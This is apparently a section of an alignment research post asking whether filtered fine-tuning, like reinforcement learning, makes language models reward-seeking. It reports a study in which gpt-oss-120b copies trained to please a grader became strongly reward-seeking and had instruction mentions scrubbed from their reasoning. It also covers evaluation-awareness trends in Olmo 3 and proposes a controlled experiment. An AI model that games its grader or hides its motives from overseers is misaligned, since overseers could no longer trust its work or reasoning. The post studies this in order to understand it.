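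### Has anyone tested imitation in the same way?

Højmark and colleagues used a form of filtered fine-tuning to create models with known loyalties, so they could check that their measurement worked. They told gpt-oss-120b to serve the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and kept only the episodes whose final action matched that authority's wishes. The model then rewrote its reasoning to remove any mention of the instruction, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy on each authority's episodes. Their experiments don't compare filtered fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same tasks.

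The copy trained to please the grader became strongly reward-seeking. On short Python tasks, swapping the preferences of the grader and users changed how often it wrote comprehensions by 81 percentage points. Supervised training on filtered episodes can therefore produce reward-seeking when the episodes display it. The researchers deliberately wrote the motive into the data, so this doesn't show that an ordinary filter for correct or approved work would have the same effect. Training a copy to please users worked less well. On three of the four evaluations, that copy still leaned slightly toward the grader, a tendency that the original model already had and that fine-tuning did not fully remove.

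Olmo 3 provides some indirect evidence on a trait related to reward-seeking, the tendency to mention in its reasoning that it may be undergoing a test. According to *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, such remarks are very rare during pretraining, at about 1%, become much more common with supervised fine-tuning, nearly vanish with DPO, and increase again with reinforcement learning. A model can mention a test without caring about its grade, so these remarks don't measure reward-seeking. But the results do show that supervised training can also increase awareness of evaluation, and that not every preference-based method does.

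A direct comparison would train three copies of one model on the same tasks with the same grader. The first copy would undergo reinforcement learning, the second a single round of filtered fine-tuning, and the third repeated rounds on its own new outputs. Researchers would give each copy the contrasting documents and measure how far it sides with the grader. They should compare the copies at equal success rates as well as at the end of training, since a single round of imitation might produce less reward-seeking only because it changes the model less. If the third copy became as reward-seeking as the first, the cause would more likely be repeated selection for approval than the use of an explicit reward.
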